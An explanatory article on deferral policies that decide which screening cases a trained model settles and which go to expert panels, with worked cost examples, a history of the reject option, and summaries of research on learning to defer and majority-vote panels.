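# Deferral policies in human-algorithm screening: when an expert committee should decide and when a trained model should

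## What is a deferral policy?

A deferral policy is a rule that determines which cases a trained model settles outright and which go to human experts. Such a rule is useful to organisations that judge large numbers of similar cases, such as mammograms, grant proposals, job applications or reports of child abuse, because expert time is scarce and a model can process every case in minutes.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a funder has 1,000 applications and a panel with time to read 300 of them. The funder is screening, which means sorting a large set of cases into those that go forward, here to an interview, and those that do not. A panel, or committee, is two or more experts with a stated rule for combining their judgments on a case, such as a majority vote. The funder also has a model, trained on earlier rounds, that gives each application a score between 0 and 1, an estimate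 of the probability that it deserves to go forward. In this example, 200 applications deserve to go forward and are called positive cases, and the other 800 are negative.

The funder can rely on the scores only if they match frequencies. A model is calibrated if, of the applications it scores at about 0.3, about 30% turn out to be deserving, and likewise all along the scale. Calibration alone is not enough, though. A model that gave every application a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated in this example and of no use to anyone. The scores also have to spread the cases out, as they do here:

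| Score | Applications | Deserving | Not deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 220 | 55 | 165 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Above 0.7 | 100 | 85 | 15 |

Without a panel, the funder would pick a threshold, say 0.5, and send forward every application that scores above it. It would then send forward 47 applications that do not deserve it (false positives) and turn away 67 that do (false negatives). Sensitivity, the share of positive cases correctly flagged, would be 133 out of 200, or about 67%. Specificity, the share of negative cases correctly cleared, would be 753 out of 800, or 94%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it to 0.1, for example, would raise sensitivity to 94% and reduce specificity to about 74%.

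With a panel, the funder can use two thresholds. The model rejects the 600 applications scoring below 0.1 and advances the 100 above 0.7, and the panel decides the 300 in between. The range from 0.1 to 0.7 is the deferral band, and the deferral rate is 30%. The model makes 27 errors on the 700 applications it decides. On the other 300, the single threshold at 0.5 would have produced 87 errors. If the two kinds of error count equally, the panel must therefore get fewer than 87 of those applications wrong to reduce the total. If it gets 50 wrong, the total falls from 114 errors to 77. If it gets 100 wrong, the total rises to 127. The model's predictions are least certain for these 300 applications, and the panel may not find them any easier to judge.

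### Advice, deferral and pooling

People often lump deferral together with two other ways of using a model and an expert on the same stream of cases.

Under advice, the expert decides every case after seeing the model's output. Under deferral, either the expert or the model decides each case. Under pooling, both judge the case and a formula combines their judgments, for instance by averaging them. For example, suppose the model scores an application at 0.4, and the panel, without seeing that score, would give it an 80% chance of deserving an interview. Under deferral, the score falls inside the band, so the panel decides and the application goes forward. Pooling with equal weights gives 0.6, which also clears a threshold of 0.5, but putting 80% of the weight on the model and 20% on the panel gives 0.48, which fails. Under advice, nobody can predict the result, because it depends on how far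 the panel members change their judgment when they see the 0.4.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computer-science literature, draws much the same line. Its example is an online forum that looks for hate speech and for users at risk of self-harm. In one family of approaches, called human overseeing, a moderator sees the message and the model's prediction, then accepts or overrules the prediction. In another, called learning to abstain, a separate component called the orchestrator assigns each message to either the moderator or the model, and only that one judges it. In another family, person and model correct each other's reasoning over repeated rounds, which takes more expert time per case and so is unlikely to suit screening in bulk. Pooling has a long history in business forecasting and may be the oldest of these ideas there. *Harmonizing Safety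 and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) cites work from 1990 on combining separate human and algorithmic outputs.

Advice and pooling both require an expert judgment on all 1,000 applications, but the funder has enough expert time for only 300. Of the three approaches, only deferral reduces the number of applications experts must read. It also makes mistakes easier to trace, because either the model or the panel makes each decision. Under advice, a bad decision could come from a poor score, a poor reading or too much faith in the score.

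A policy can combine deferral with advice. For example, a funder can defer 300 cases to the panel and still show it the model's scores for those cases. Zhalechian and colleagues designed their policy so it could pass extra information to the experts along with the deferred cases.

The verb "defer" is confusing because it can describe either the model or the people handing over a decision. In machine learning, the model defers to people. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, instead has a scenario called "deferring entirely to an algorithm", in which people hand over every screening decision.

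### Forms of the two-phase rule

Most deferral policies screen cases in two phases. Either the expert committee or the model handles all the cases first, and the other then handles those left undecided. These policies also differ in what the model is allowed to do.

Under the funder's rule, the model goes first and can accept or reject. Zhalechian and colleagues propose a similar rule for the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA clears over 3,000 devices a year this way and aims to decide within 90 days. Some of these devices are later recalled, which means they are corrected or taken off the market. The proposed model estimates the risk of a recall from what the agency knows when the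 device is submitted. The rule recommends accepting low-risk devices and rejecting high-risk ones, and it sends those in between to FDA committees for closer review.

The two thresholds are hard to set. If they are set cautiously, the model rarely errs on the cases it decides, but it sends so many others to the experts that they have almost as much work as before. Zhalechian and colleagues therefore cap the share of devices that may go to committee and search for the best thresholds under that cap. Their model predicts recalls only moderately well. Given one device that was recalled and one that was not, it ranks the recalled device as riskier about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, using data on over 31,000 submissions, they estimate that the policy would lower the recall rate by 32.9% (from 10.3% to about 6.9%) and the workload by 40.5%. They call this evaluation conservative,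 but it relies on past submissions, and the results could differ in a live process with real committees.

A more cautious organisation can let the model decide in one direction only. If the funder wants every application to be read by a human before it reaches an interview, the model may reject applications but not send them forward, and the panel reads the rest. In the example, 400 applications score above 0.1, which is 100 too many for the panel, so the lower threshold has to rise until the model rejects another 100. If those 100 have an average score of 0.15, they include 15 deserving ones. The model still makes 27 mistakes, but all 27 are now rejections of deserving applicants whose applications no human read. The panel also spends a third of its time on the 100 strongest applications, most of which were never in doubt.

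The opposite rule lets the model pass cases but never stop them. For a medical device, that would mean automatic clearance at low risk and a committee for everything else. The labels can be confusing in medicine, where to "clear" a mammogram is to find nothing wrong with it. A breast-screening programme that lets a model clear the lowest-scoring images and sends all others to radiologists never recalls a woman because of software alone, but it accepts that the software will miss some cancers in images no radiologist sees. The choice between the two one-sided rules depends on which error the organisation is prepared to make without a human reader, and the right rule for a funder may not suit a hospital.

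The panel can also go first, which suits a new programme with no past rounds for a model to learn from. The panel reads 300 applications, and the model learns from those decisions and then sorts the remaining 700. The funder should draw the 300 at random, since a model trained only on polished applications will sort the rest poorly. In this order, the score estimates the probability that the panel *would* send an application forward, which is not the same as the probability that it deserves to go forward. If the panel undervalues applicants from small universities, the model will learn to do the same when it sorts the other 700.

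How much this matters depends on how good the panel's judgment was to begin with. According to the psychologists Robin Hogarth, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, intuition deserves trust when the expert has long practice in a stable environment and gets reliable feedback. Saghafian and Idan (2024), who are enthusiastic about models that learn from expert intuition, repeat this condition in *Effective Generative AI*. A radiologist who hears about biopsy results comes fairly close to meeting it, but a grant panel seldom learns what would have become of the proposals it turned down.

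### The word "centaur"

Writers often call these systems centaurs, a term they use in at least two senses. The word became popular through chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov arranged a match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov each used a PC running a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with the computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machine had wiped out his advantage in calculating tactics.

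"Freestyle" tournaments then let people enter with any mix of humans and computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with modest ratings of 1685 and 1398, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one of these with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Kasparov credited their skill at steering their machines: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The freestyle scene called a human-computer team a "centaur", though Kasparov's essay does not use the word. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* mentions a "German centaur team", and *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study of such games, gives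 "centaur" as the common name.

People have long repeated Kasparov's remark outside chess, but tournament results soon cast doubt on the facts behind it. In June 2007, a 32-processor computer playing on its own finished first of 112 in the qualifying stage of the sixth event in the series (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). Humans recovered in the final on 22 to 24 June, where the programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an International Master, took the title and the lone machine came sixth (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The León match also didn't test a deferral policy, which would give some moves to the machine and others to the human. The player saw the program's analysis as advice and chose every move himself.

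"Centaur" now broadly means any system that combines human and algorithmic judgment. Saghafian and Idan mention Robert Work, a former United States deputy secretary of defense, who argued for "centaur" weapons systems that would require human control. They use the term much more narrowly themselves. They compare the usual human-in-the-loop system to a partnership between two firms, each of which may or may not listen to the other, and a centaur to a merger. In their centaur, human intuition enters the model as data and changes its weights. A deferral policy with two thresholds is a centaur only in the broad sense, because the model and panel stay separate. The panel-first rule is closer to the narrow sense because its model learns from expert decisions, though Saghafian and Idan want the humans and the model to learn from each other. When someone claims that "centaurs" beat algorithms, it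 therefore matters which kind of system they built.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer long predates this vocabulary. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for machines that read characters on business documents, such as the magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. Agrawala reprinted the paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), and the bibliography VisionBib, in *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, credits it with the first use of rejection in classification. Smudged print and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, and Chow's design let the machine reject those instead of guessing. He assigned a penalty to each outcome, with a rejection penalized more than a correct reading but less than a misreading. Some misreadings can also be worse than others. Mistaking a four for an asterisk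 may do less harm than mistaking it for a nine, presumably because an asterisk in a sum of money is more obviously an error. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a later paper by Chow, describes the best possible rejection rule and shows how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

Chow set a fixed penalty for rejecting a character, regardless of what happened to it afterwards, including whether a clerk read it correctly. Sixty years later, *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) took the human's performance into account. Its model can either predict or output PASS, which sends the case to an outside decision-maker who may know things the model does not and who may also be biased or erratic. The paper coined the term "learning to defer" for training the model so that the whole system, including the human, does as well as possible.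 In one of its examples, a model is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, so under a reject option it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should keep the cases despite its uncertainty.

Madras and colleagues also proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs. The two coincide when the human's expected loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an expert who never errs. Real experts are better at some cases than at others, and research on learning to defer has grown accordingly. Punzi and colleagues selected 53 papers on learning to defer and 37 on learning to reject for their survey.

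## Which cases are worth sending to experts?

The funder chose its deferral band, 0.1 to 0.7, because those scores looked uncertain and the panel had time to read that many applications. Neither reason shows that panel review is useful in that band. To find out, the funder has to assign a loss to each kind of error and to the panel's time. It can then compare, for each application, the loss from letting the model decide with the loss from asking the panel.

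### The cost comparison

If the model decides a case, the expected loss is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of that error. If the experts decide, there is still an expected loss, because experts make mistakes too, and the organisation also pays for their time. The rule is therefore to defer a case when

*the model's expected loss > the experts' expected loss + the cost of a review.*

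The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual cases, and this rule picks the option with the lower loss for each one. As long as sending one case to the experts does not affect any other, no policy that uses the same information can do better. In practice, the organisation has to estimate both losses from past data, and errors in those estimates can lead the rule to pick the wrong option.

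In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied this comparison to a model that uses weather and river-flow records to predict whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. In their main scenario, which they call illustrative, a missed warm day has a cost of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If the reviewer never errs, a review is worthwhile when the model's chance of error is greater than the cost of the review divided by the cost of the error. That threshold is 1 in 100 when the model predicts a safe day and 1 in 3 when it predicts a warm day.

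The learned policy sent 44% of days to expert review. The model was right on about 93% of those days, close to its overall accuracy. The policy selected days when an error would have serious consequences, rather than days when the model was most often wrong.

Like the funder's panel, the reviewers improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the model on the cases they receive, which here means more than about 93% of the time. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

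### Chow's rule, and a case where it fails

Chow studied a simpler rule for character recognition, which is to defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. This rule follows from the cost comparison if both kinds of error carry the same loss and the experts' expected loss is the same on every case. Suppose each error has a loss of 1, so the model's expected loss is its probability of error. If the experts' expected loss is 0.1 and a review costs 0.05, the funder should defer whenever the model's chance of error is above 0.15, which means every score between 0.15 and 0.85. Because the experts' expected loss doesn't vary, the model's confidence alone determines which cases to defer.

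As in the melanoma example, this goes wrong when the experts are no better than the model on the cases where it is unsure. Suppose the funder has 100 applications in established fields and 100 in a new one, and the panel has time to review only 100 of them. Both types of error again count equally. In the established fields, the model errs on 25% of applications and the panel on 10%. In the new field, the model errs on 35% and the panel, which knows the field no better, on 40%. If the model decides all 200, it makes 60 errors. Chow's rule sends the new field to the panel, because the model is least confident there, and the total rises to 65. Sending the established fields instead reduces it to 45.

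*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition. Confidence is a good enough guide if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the model's *advantage* over whoever decides next. The second decider in the paper is a larger model, but the same mathematics applies to a panel. The condition fails when the second decider is a specialist, good on some cases and poor on others, as in the funder's new field. It also fails when some outcomes are close to random. If a proposal's success depends largely on luck, the model's confidence will be low and the proposal will be among the first that Chow's rule sends to the panel, but the panel will do no better than chance.

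More elaborate rules don't reliably beat Chow's rule. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error from six groups of signals, including disagreement among several models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, but its loss was 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule. One likely reason is that it had to distinguish risks just below 1% from those just above, using only 1,195 past days. When they repeated the comparison with 12 other prediction models, each approach did better on six. The reviewers in these comparisons were simulated and made no errors, so their expected loss was the same on every case. This condition favours Chow's rule, so the results are weak evidence about panels with real blind spots.

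### A worked deferral band

Now suppose the two errors have different costs. Missing a good application costs the funder 10, passing a bad one costs 1 and a review costs 0.2. The panel has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, so it turns away a tenth of the good applications it reads and passes a tenth of the bad ones. For an application with score x, the funder has three options:

- Rejecting it costs 10 with probability x, so the expected cost is 10x.
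- Passing it costs 1 with probability 1 − x, so the expected cost is 1 − x.
- Sending it to the panel costs 0.2 for the review, plus 0.1 × 10x for a possible miss and 0.1 × (1 − x) for a possible false pass, which comes to 0.3 + 0.9x.

For an application with score x, rejection has a lower expected loss than sending it to the panel when 10x is less than 0.3 + 0.9x, or when x is below about 0.033. Passing it has a lower expected loss than sending it to the panel when 1 − x is less than 0.3 + 0.9x, or when x is above about 0.37. The model should therefore reject applications scoring below 0.033 and pass those above 0.37, and the panel should decide the rest.

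The panel here is equally accurate on every case, but its expected loss still rises with the score, because higher-scoring applications are more likely to be good and a mistake on a good application carries the larger loss. Unequal losses are therefore enough on their own to make Chow's fixed confidence threshold unsuitable.

The band also sits much lower than intuition suggests. An application scoring 0.5 is the one about which the model knows least, yet it should go straight through, since a 50% chance of wasting 1 is a better bet than a panel that may throw away 10. Review is worth most at 1/11, or about 0.091, where rejecting and passing cost the same and the model has no good option. Either choice costs 0.909 there, while the panel's errors cost 0.182. The difference, about 0.73, is the most that a review can ever be worth. If a review costs more than that, the band vanishes and the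 model should decide everything:

| Cost of a review | Model rejects below | Model passes above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.474 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.368 |
| 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.263 |
| 0.6 | 0.077 | 0.158 |
| 0.73 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Even when panel reviews are free, the model should decide the most clear-cut applications, because the panel's errors on them do more harm than the model's.

To see what the band is worth, suppose the funder's 1,000 applications divide as follows. Below 0.033 there are 500 applications, of which 6 are deserving. Between 0.033 and 0.37 there are 270, of which 40 are deserving, and above 0.37 there are 230, of which 154 are deserving. These figures agree with the funder's original table, and they give these expected costs:

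| Policy | Applications the panel reads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 717 |
| Panel alone | 1,000 | 480 |
| Model alone, threshold 0.1 | 0 | 332 |
| Deferral band 0.1 to 0.7 | 300 | 318 |
| Deferral band 0.033 to 0.37 | 270 | 253 |

The largest saving comes from moving the model's own threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, near the point where the two errors balance, which doesn't involve the panel. After that change, the original band saves almost nothing more, while the new one saves another 79 with fewer readings. Yu and colleagues found something similar on the Columbia River, where a fully automatic policy with a threshold set by the costs came to 0.596 per day, close to the 0.567 that their learned policy achieved by sending 44% of days to perfect reviewers. When a deferral policy beats a model with a badly placed threshold, most of its advantage may come from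 the model's poor threshold.

More applications advance under the new band, about 289 compared with 212 under the old one. The penalty of 1 for passing a bad application therefore has to include the interview it uses.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that the best band of scores to send for review depends on the goal. If the goal is to get as many cases right as possible and the reviewers are perfect, reviewing a case with score p reduces the expected number of errors by p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The best cases to review are therefore those nearest 0.5, and the band is symmetric. If the goal is a high F1 score, a common measure that balances sensitivity against the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, the best single threshold is at or below 0.5 and the band may be asymmetric. An organisation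 that copies a symmetric band from a system built for accuracy will therefore misplace it if one type of error matters more to it than the other.

### Limited capacity as a higher price

The comparison so far assumes that the panel can read every application for which a review is worth its cost. At a cost of 0.2, that means 270 applications, which is within the panel's limit of 300. If two members resign and the panel can read only 180, the funder can raise the assumed cost of a review above 0.2 until only 180 applications remain in the band. This works better than picking 180 of the 270 at random. If 180 applications score between 0.055 and 0.26, the assumed cost should be 0.4.

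The applications that drop out are at the edges of the band, where a review saves least. The price also measures the value of extra capacity. At the new edges, one more reading reduces the expected cost of errors by 0.4, so the funder should pay for extra reading time if it costs less than 0.4 per application.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a cap on the deferral rate always corresponds to some fixed penalty per deferral. Yu and colleagues reach the same policy by ranking cases by how much a review would save, then working down the list until the reviewers run out of time or the saving reaches zero. Because each case saves no more than the one before, extra capacity has diminishing returns. Muric and Minton found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 cases. They also estimate that, on a real system for matching duplicate records, reviewing fewer than 3% of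 pairs would give an F1 score above 0.985, but they had no true labels for those pairs and assumed calibrated scores and perfect reviewers.

A threshold on the expected benefit of deferral can fail when many cases have the same score. If 400 applications all score 0.2 and the panel has time for 100, any threshold sends either all 400 or none of them to the panel. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the human is always right, yet the threshold method defers nothing. Deferring a random share of the tied cases keeps the panel within its limit and still reduces errors. Ties will be common with models that give only coarse scores, such as a risk grade from 1 to 5.

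Cases also take different amounts of time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows an organisation to state its capacity in reviewer-hours instead of cases. The penalty for using reviewers then applies to each hour, so a 60-page application needs a larger expected saving than a 10-page one to be included in the band. The penalty can also change as work comes in. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), the training procedure raises the penalty for using people whenever their workload exceeds an upper limit. A second penalty grows when their workload falls below a lower limit, which keeps people involved.

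### When the model may decide in only one direction

When one kind of error costs far more than the other, the calculation can produce a model that makes only one of the two decisions and refers all other cases. If missing a good application cost 1,000 instead of 10, the model should reject only applications scoring below about 0.0003. Few models ever give such a low score, so in practice this one would only pass applications or refer them. The upper threshold would also fall, to about 0.007, because the panel misses one good application in ten, and at that cost the funder can hardly trust the panel to reject anything either. If passing a bad case were the far worse error, as with a dangerous medical device, the model would only reject or refer.

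The spread of the model's scores matters as much as the harm each kind of error causes. When a disease is rare, a model may score most scans close to zero and almost none above 0.8. It can then clear many scans with little risk, but its scores are hardly ever high enough to justify calling a patient back without a radiologist. A screening programme can therefore end up using the model only to clear scans, even though missing a cancer is worse than calling back a healthy patient.

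Another reason for caution is that rejections are final. The interview gives the funder a second chance to notice a weak application it has passed, but nobody looks again at a strong one it has rejected, so nobody corrects the error or learns from it. The rejection threshold also lies at the very low end of the scale, where the training data contain few positive cases. The funder's lower threshold of 0.033 is useful only if the model can distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% chance, which it probably can't if it was trained on a few hundred past applications.

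A one-sided rule raises the total cost, though. In the worked example, if the model may pass applications but not reject them, the panel has to read 770 and the total cost rises from 253 to 348. If the model may reject but not pass, the panel reads 500 and the total is 385. Both totals are higher than the 332 for the model alone. In the first case the panel spends most of its time on hopeless applications and passes a tenth of them. In the second it rejects about 15 strong applicants whom the model would have passed. A funder that insists on a human reader before every rejection therefore needs a reason not counted in these totals, such as a duty to give applicants an explanation, or evidence that its panel is much better than 90% accurate on those applications.

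*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes safeguards for a one-sided rule under which software may accept a document it has read or send it to a person, but may not reject it. The organisation sets the acceptance threshold on one set of data and tests it on another. If no threshold keeps errors and workload within the agreed limits, the software may not run unattended, and the organisation may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The loss after review includes reviewers' mistakes and the cases they fail to resolve. The proposal is theoretical and has not been tried with real reviewers.

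### What experts know that the model does not

Using 0.9 for the panel's sensitivity and specificity assumes that the panel is that accurate among applications to which the model gives the *same* score. A panel that is right 90% of the time over all applications may owe much of that record to easy ones, which the model would also get right. If both figures are only 0.7 for applications in the middle, the panel's expected cost becomes 0.5 + 2.7x and the band shrinks to between about 0.07 and 0.135.

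A panel will add little if it reads the same form as the model and weighs it in much the same way. To do better, the experts need either better judgment about the same facts or facts that the model lacks. Madras and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can order more tests on a deferred case. A grant panel may know that a laboratory has just lost its director, or that "solid work" is the highest praise a particular referee gives.

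Such knowledge usually takes time to acquire. Fish, Sen and Ziani (2025), in *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions*, analyse a two-phase process for admitting doctoral students. A central office first admits some applicants whose test scores clear a threshold. Professors can then read more files, each requiring a fixed amount of effort, and judge how well an applicant's interests fit their laboratory. The central office ignores fit, so the students it picks are only average in that respect. Professors who care more about fit gain more from reading files themselves, until the effort outweighs the benefit.

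Fish and colleagues also find that leaving decisions to professors can produce large disparities in who gets in when the professors know less about some groups of applicants, for instance because they can't interpret transcripts from unfamiliar universities. These results come from a mathematical model with no admissions data, but they suggest that an organisation should ask which people its experts have private knowledge about before it defers to them.

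### When low confidence points to the wrong cases

A deferral band based on scores can use the experts' knowledge only if the model is less confident in the cases where that knowledge matters. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies this problem in ranking systems, such as film recommenders and hospital triage queues, that can hand their least confident predictions to a fallback such as manual review. Handing over more and more cases steadily improves the accuracy of the remaining predictions if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones", meaning ranges of confidence in which predictions are more accurate than those made with higher confidence. Doku admits that this condition is little more than a requirement that higher confidence go with higher accuracy. The useful part of the paper is its account of when that requirement fails.

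Doku separates uncertainty due to missing data, such as a new user with no history, from uncertainty due to missing context, such as tastes that have changed since training. In a test on 100,000 film ratings, it measured confidence by the number of earlier ratings available. For new users, abstaining on the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the system was trained on older ratings and tested on newer ones, abstaining on 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035. A film with thousands of old ratings received high confidence even if those ratings were out of date. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement among five models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point as abstention increased.

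Doku found no inversions in a test where the system sorted 10,000 hospital records into 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence ranges to 94% in the highest. But at a threshold that gave 86% accuracy, the system could handle only 8% of the records, so confidence can rank cases correctly and still save reviewers little work. The theorem also covers only the predictions the system keeps, so it does not show whether reviewers decide the other cases any better.

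Yu and colleagues found a starker failure when they applied their river model to ten other measuring stations. The model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule deferred only 8% to 36% of days because the model was often confident when it was wrong. A separate check, designed to flag days whose measurements lie far from the training data, flagged every day at every station. With perfect reviewers and no limit on their time, reviewing every day was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten stations. But when reviews are limited, a check that flags every day doesn't help decide which days to review.

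### Who should do the routing?

Many organisations already have a person decide which cases need an expert. A programme officer looks briefly at each application and decides whether it needs the full panel, or a nurse decides which patients see a specialist. A person might seem better at this than a model if the model can't always identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses when to replace a human gatekeeper with an algorithm. The gatekeeper can pick up soft information that never enters the data, such as a hesitation in a caller's voice. But because nobody else can verify these impressions, the organisation can't write a contract that rewards the gatekeeper for using them honestly. A gatekeeper who fears blame may refer too many cases, and one who wants to finish cases quickly may refer too few. Using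 an algorithm removes this distorted incentive but also loses the soft information.

The analysis gives an approximate formula for this trade-off. When there is little soft information, the algorithm is the better router if the distortion is larger than the standard deviation of the soft information, which is the typical amount by which that information would change the estimate of a case's complexity. Suppose complexity is measured in minutes of specialist time and a nurse's impressions typically shift the estimate by 10 minutes. The algorithm should route the cases if her incentives bias her referrals by 15 minutes, but the nurse should route them if the bias is only 5. With more soft information, the formula needs a correction for how many cases lie near the borderline.

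A compromise in which an algorithm screens cases before the gatekeeper sees them reduces under-referral but not over-referral. This is presumably because the algorithm can send obvious cases straight to the specialist but can't stop the gatekeeper from referring too many of the others. An organisation whose staff refer everything to be safe will therefore gain little from this compromise.

When people do the routing, the design of the model should also take their limits into account. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who decides, case by case, whether to act or to hand the decision to a machine. The person sees some features of the case and the machine sees others. Cases that look identical to the person form a category, which she has to treat alike. Greenwood and colleagues assume that she knows from experience whether the machine does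 better or worse than she does in each category.

In their main example, the person can distinguish four categories and the machine can distinguish four different ones, which gives 16 equally likely cases. Each case has a correct numerical answer, such as the highest price worth paying for an item, and the loss is the square of the error. In one of the person's categories the answer is always 40, so she gets it right every time. In the other three it varies between 0 and 40 in ways she can't see. When she decides alone, her average loss over all 16 cases is 204.

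A standard machine, built to do as well as possible on all 16 cases, reduces the team's average loss to 54.5. The person hands over the three difficult categories and keeps the easy one, but designing the machine for the easy cases too distorts its answers on the difficult ones. If the designer leaves the easy category out, the team's average loss falls to about 5.3. The resulting machine is worse overall, because its average loss in the easy category rises from 590 to about 1,049. If the person hands over an easy case by mistake, the result will be much worse than with the standard machine.

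A funder whose staff always send clinical trials to the panel should train the model without clinical trials and make sure that none reach it. Finding the best division of cases between people and the model is harder when there are many categories, because the cases people give the model depend on how well it handles them, and the best model depends on which cases it receives. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The obvious approach is to release a model, see which cases people use it for, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This often worked well in their simulations, but it can settle on a division that is not the best, even though another round of retraining would not improve it.

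## How many experts should judge a deferred case?

In the examples above, the funder's panel acted as a single judge with fixed accuracy and cost. But the funder also chooses how many people read each application. Every case the model decides frees expert time, which the funder can save or use for a second or third opinion on a harder case.

### Dividing a fixed budget of effort

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat this choice as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the model's loss on case x, and let f(x, k) be the experts' loss on the same case after k units of effort. A unit could be one doctor's opinion or a fixed amount of time. The organisation has B units in total. It picks a set S of cases for the model, leaves the remaining set T to experts, and chooses the effort k(x) for each case in T so as to minimise

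*the sum of g(x) over S + the sum of f(x, k(x)) over T,*

where the efforts add up to no more than B.

Nobody knows f for every case and every level of effort, so Raghu and colleagues simplify by giving each deferred case the same effort. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 readings, for example, deferring a third of the cases allows three readings of each. The triage score of a case is then f(x, 3) − g(x), the loss expected from three readers minus the loss expected from the model. The model takes the cases with the highest scores. Deferring half the cases would allow only two readings of each and change the scores, so the organisation has to repeat the calculation for each possible split and keep the best one.

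Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage from high blood sugar that can lead to blindness, and to decide whether a patient needs a specialist. One neural network made that decision. Two smaller networks estimated how likely doctors were to disagree about a photograph and how likely the main network was to get it wrong. The triage score was the difference between these estimates.

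Many doctors graded each test photograph individually, and a grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion counted as the truth. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs, the network alone on about 4%, and the best split between network and doctors on about 3.5%. The doctors did better than the network on only about 5% of the photographs, so part of the gain came from having several opinions on the deferred ones.

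Raghu and colleagues simulated a panel by drawing at random from the grades that doctors had already given and taking the majority, so no doctor in this study spent more time on hard photographs. The network also dates from 2019, and a better one would leave fewer cases worth deferring. A more lasting finding is that the gains depend heavily on predicting who will make a mistake. The gains were much larger when they ranked the photographs by the errors that doctors and the network really made, which nobody could know in advance.

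The main network made no errors on the 44% of photographs ranked safest to automate. A clinic that considers a software error far worse than a doctor's error might still automate those. On a second set of photographs, with noisier labels, the error-free share fell to about 10%, because one of three training runs ranked two of the network's errors among the safest cases. The absence of errors in a small sample is also weak evidence, since a model with no errors on 300 cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

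### What three readers are worth

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases and time for 1,000 readings, and each reader is right 80% of the time. One reading per case produces 200 errors. Suppose instead that the model takes the 667 easiest cases and gets 5% of them wrong, or 33 cases. Three readers judge each of the other 333, and the majority decides. If the readers err independently, the probability that at least two of them are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The three-reader panels therefore make about 35 errors, and the total falls to 68.

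That is probably too optimistic, because the cases the model defers are likely to be hard for people too. If readers are right on only 70% of them, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time and the total is about 105 errors. Readers who average 80% overall must be right on about 85% of the easy cases, so they would have made 100 errors there, compared with the model's 33. Using the model on the easy cases therefore accounts for 67 of the 95 errors avoided, and using panels on the deferred cases for only 28.

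Larger panels reduce errors further, but by less each time. These are the majority's error rates when readers err independently:

| Accuracy of each reader | 1 reader | 3 readers | 5 readers | 7 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 60% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

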